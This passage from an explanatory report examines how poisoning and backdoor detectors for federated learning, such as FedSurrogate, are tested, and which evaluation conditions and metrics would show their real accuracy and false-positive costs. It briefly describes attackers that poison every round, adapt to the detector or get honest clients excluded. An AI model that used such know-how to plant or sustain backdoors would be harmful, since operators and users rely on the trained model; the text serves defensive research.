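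This evidence covers what the software includes, not how operators use it. A hospital consortium could investigate a suspicious member by phone, and a company could run its own detector without publishing it. Still, the evidence suggests that simple averaging is the normal starting point. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote in 2021 that averaging was the only rule in practical use, which they attributed to its efficiency.

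Khan et al. and Chen et al. both simulated their attackers. Their experiments can show what an attack would do under given conditions, but not how often anyone attacks a real system or how many honest clients an operator would exclude while looking for attackers.

### Which test conditions favour a detector?

FedSurrogate's main tests had a typical set-up. Most of the choices behind such tests have effects in both directions.

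| Choice | How it helps a detector | How it makes detection or replacement harder |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 30 clients | Each client has more data, so honest updates are less noisy | The server has fewer honest clients to learn from |
| Every client present each round | The server gets a full history, and an honest majority in the pool is a majority in every round | Attackers can poison every round |
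| 20% malicious | Similar attackers form a visible group, and a larger share of flags are correct | Attacks are stronger, and more potential donors are malicious |
| Small, balanced image datasets | Honest updates tend to be similar | The undefended model may lose so little accuracy that a good defence can't show much benefit |

Full participation is probably the biggest advantage for FedSurrogate, because its rescue step averages a client's score over many rounds. The high share of malicious clients also helps that step.

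Replacement is also easier in these tests than it may be in deployment. When researchers divide one dataset among 20 clients, several clients usually have examples of each class, so a typical donor can supply much of what a wrongly flagged client would have contributed. In a deployed system, only one client may have examples of a particular dialect or disease, and no donor could supply them if that client were wrongly flagged.

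### What a convincing test would report

Researchers would need to run the same detector several times, changing only what happens to the flagged clients, to separate the effect of replacement from the effect of detection. The server could keep the flagged clients, drop them, reduce their weight, or replace them with a matching or a random donor. Another run that removes exactly the true attackers would show how much the detector's mistakes reduce accuracy. Researchers should repeat each version with several random seeds.

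The tests should include rounds without attackers, as well as malicious shares of perhaps 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. For phones, the server should draw clients at random from a large pool. For a consortium, it should include every member and test what happens when one is compromised. The most useful results would be:

1. The true-positive and false-positive rates, both per round and over the whole run. The second set should include the share of honest clients that the server ever excludes, and how long it excludes them.
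2. The false-positive rate for clients with rare data, along with the final model's accuracy for each client and class. An average over all honest clients could hide a detector that always excludes the same one.
3. The share of substitutes that are malicious, and how closely the honest ones match the clients they replace. In a simulation, the researchers could calculate the update that the flagged client would have sent if it were honest and measure the difference.
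4. Attack success and ordinary accuracy averaged over the final rounds, with their variation. The results should also show how long a backdoor survives after the server replaces the attacker.
5. The same measurements against attackers that know the detector and the donor rule, train for as long as honest clients, and may try to become donors or get an honest rival excluded. Researchers should fix the defence's settings before running these attacks.
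6. The extra computing time, communication and loss of privacy, including any reference data or audits that the operator needs.

The number of different honest clients matters as much as the number of rounds. If a detector checks 300 randomly chosen honest clients once each and flags none, researchers can be about 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below 1%. Checking the same 16 clients over 100 rounds gives 1,600 results, but they aren't independent and show little about how the detector would treat a new client with different data.

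An operator could run the detector during live training without acting on its flags. The operator could audit a random sample of flagged and unflagged clients to estimate how often the detector flags honest clients and misses malicious ones, and could add a few test attackers to a separate copy of the model. This would measure false positives on real data before any honest client was removed, although it would reveal little about attackers the operator hadn't thought to imitate.
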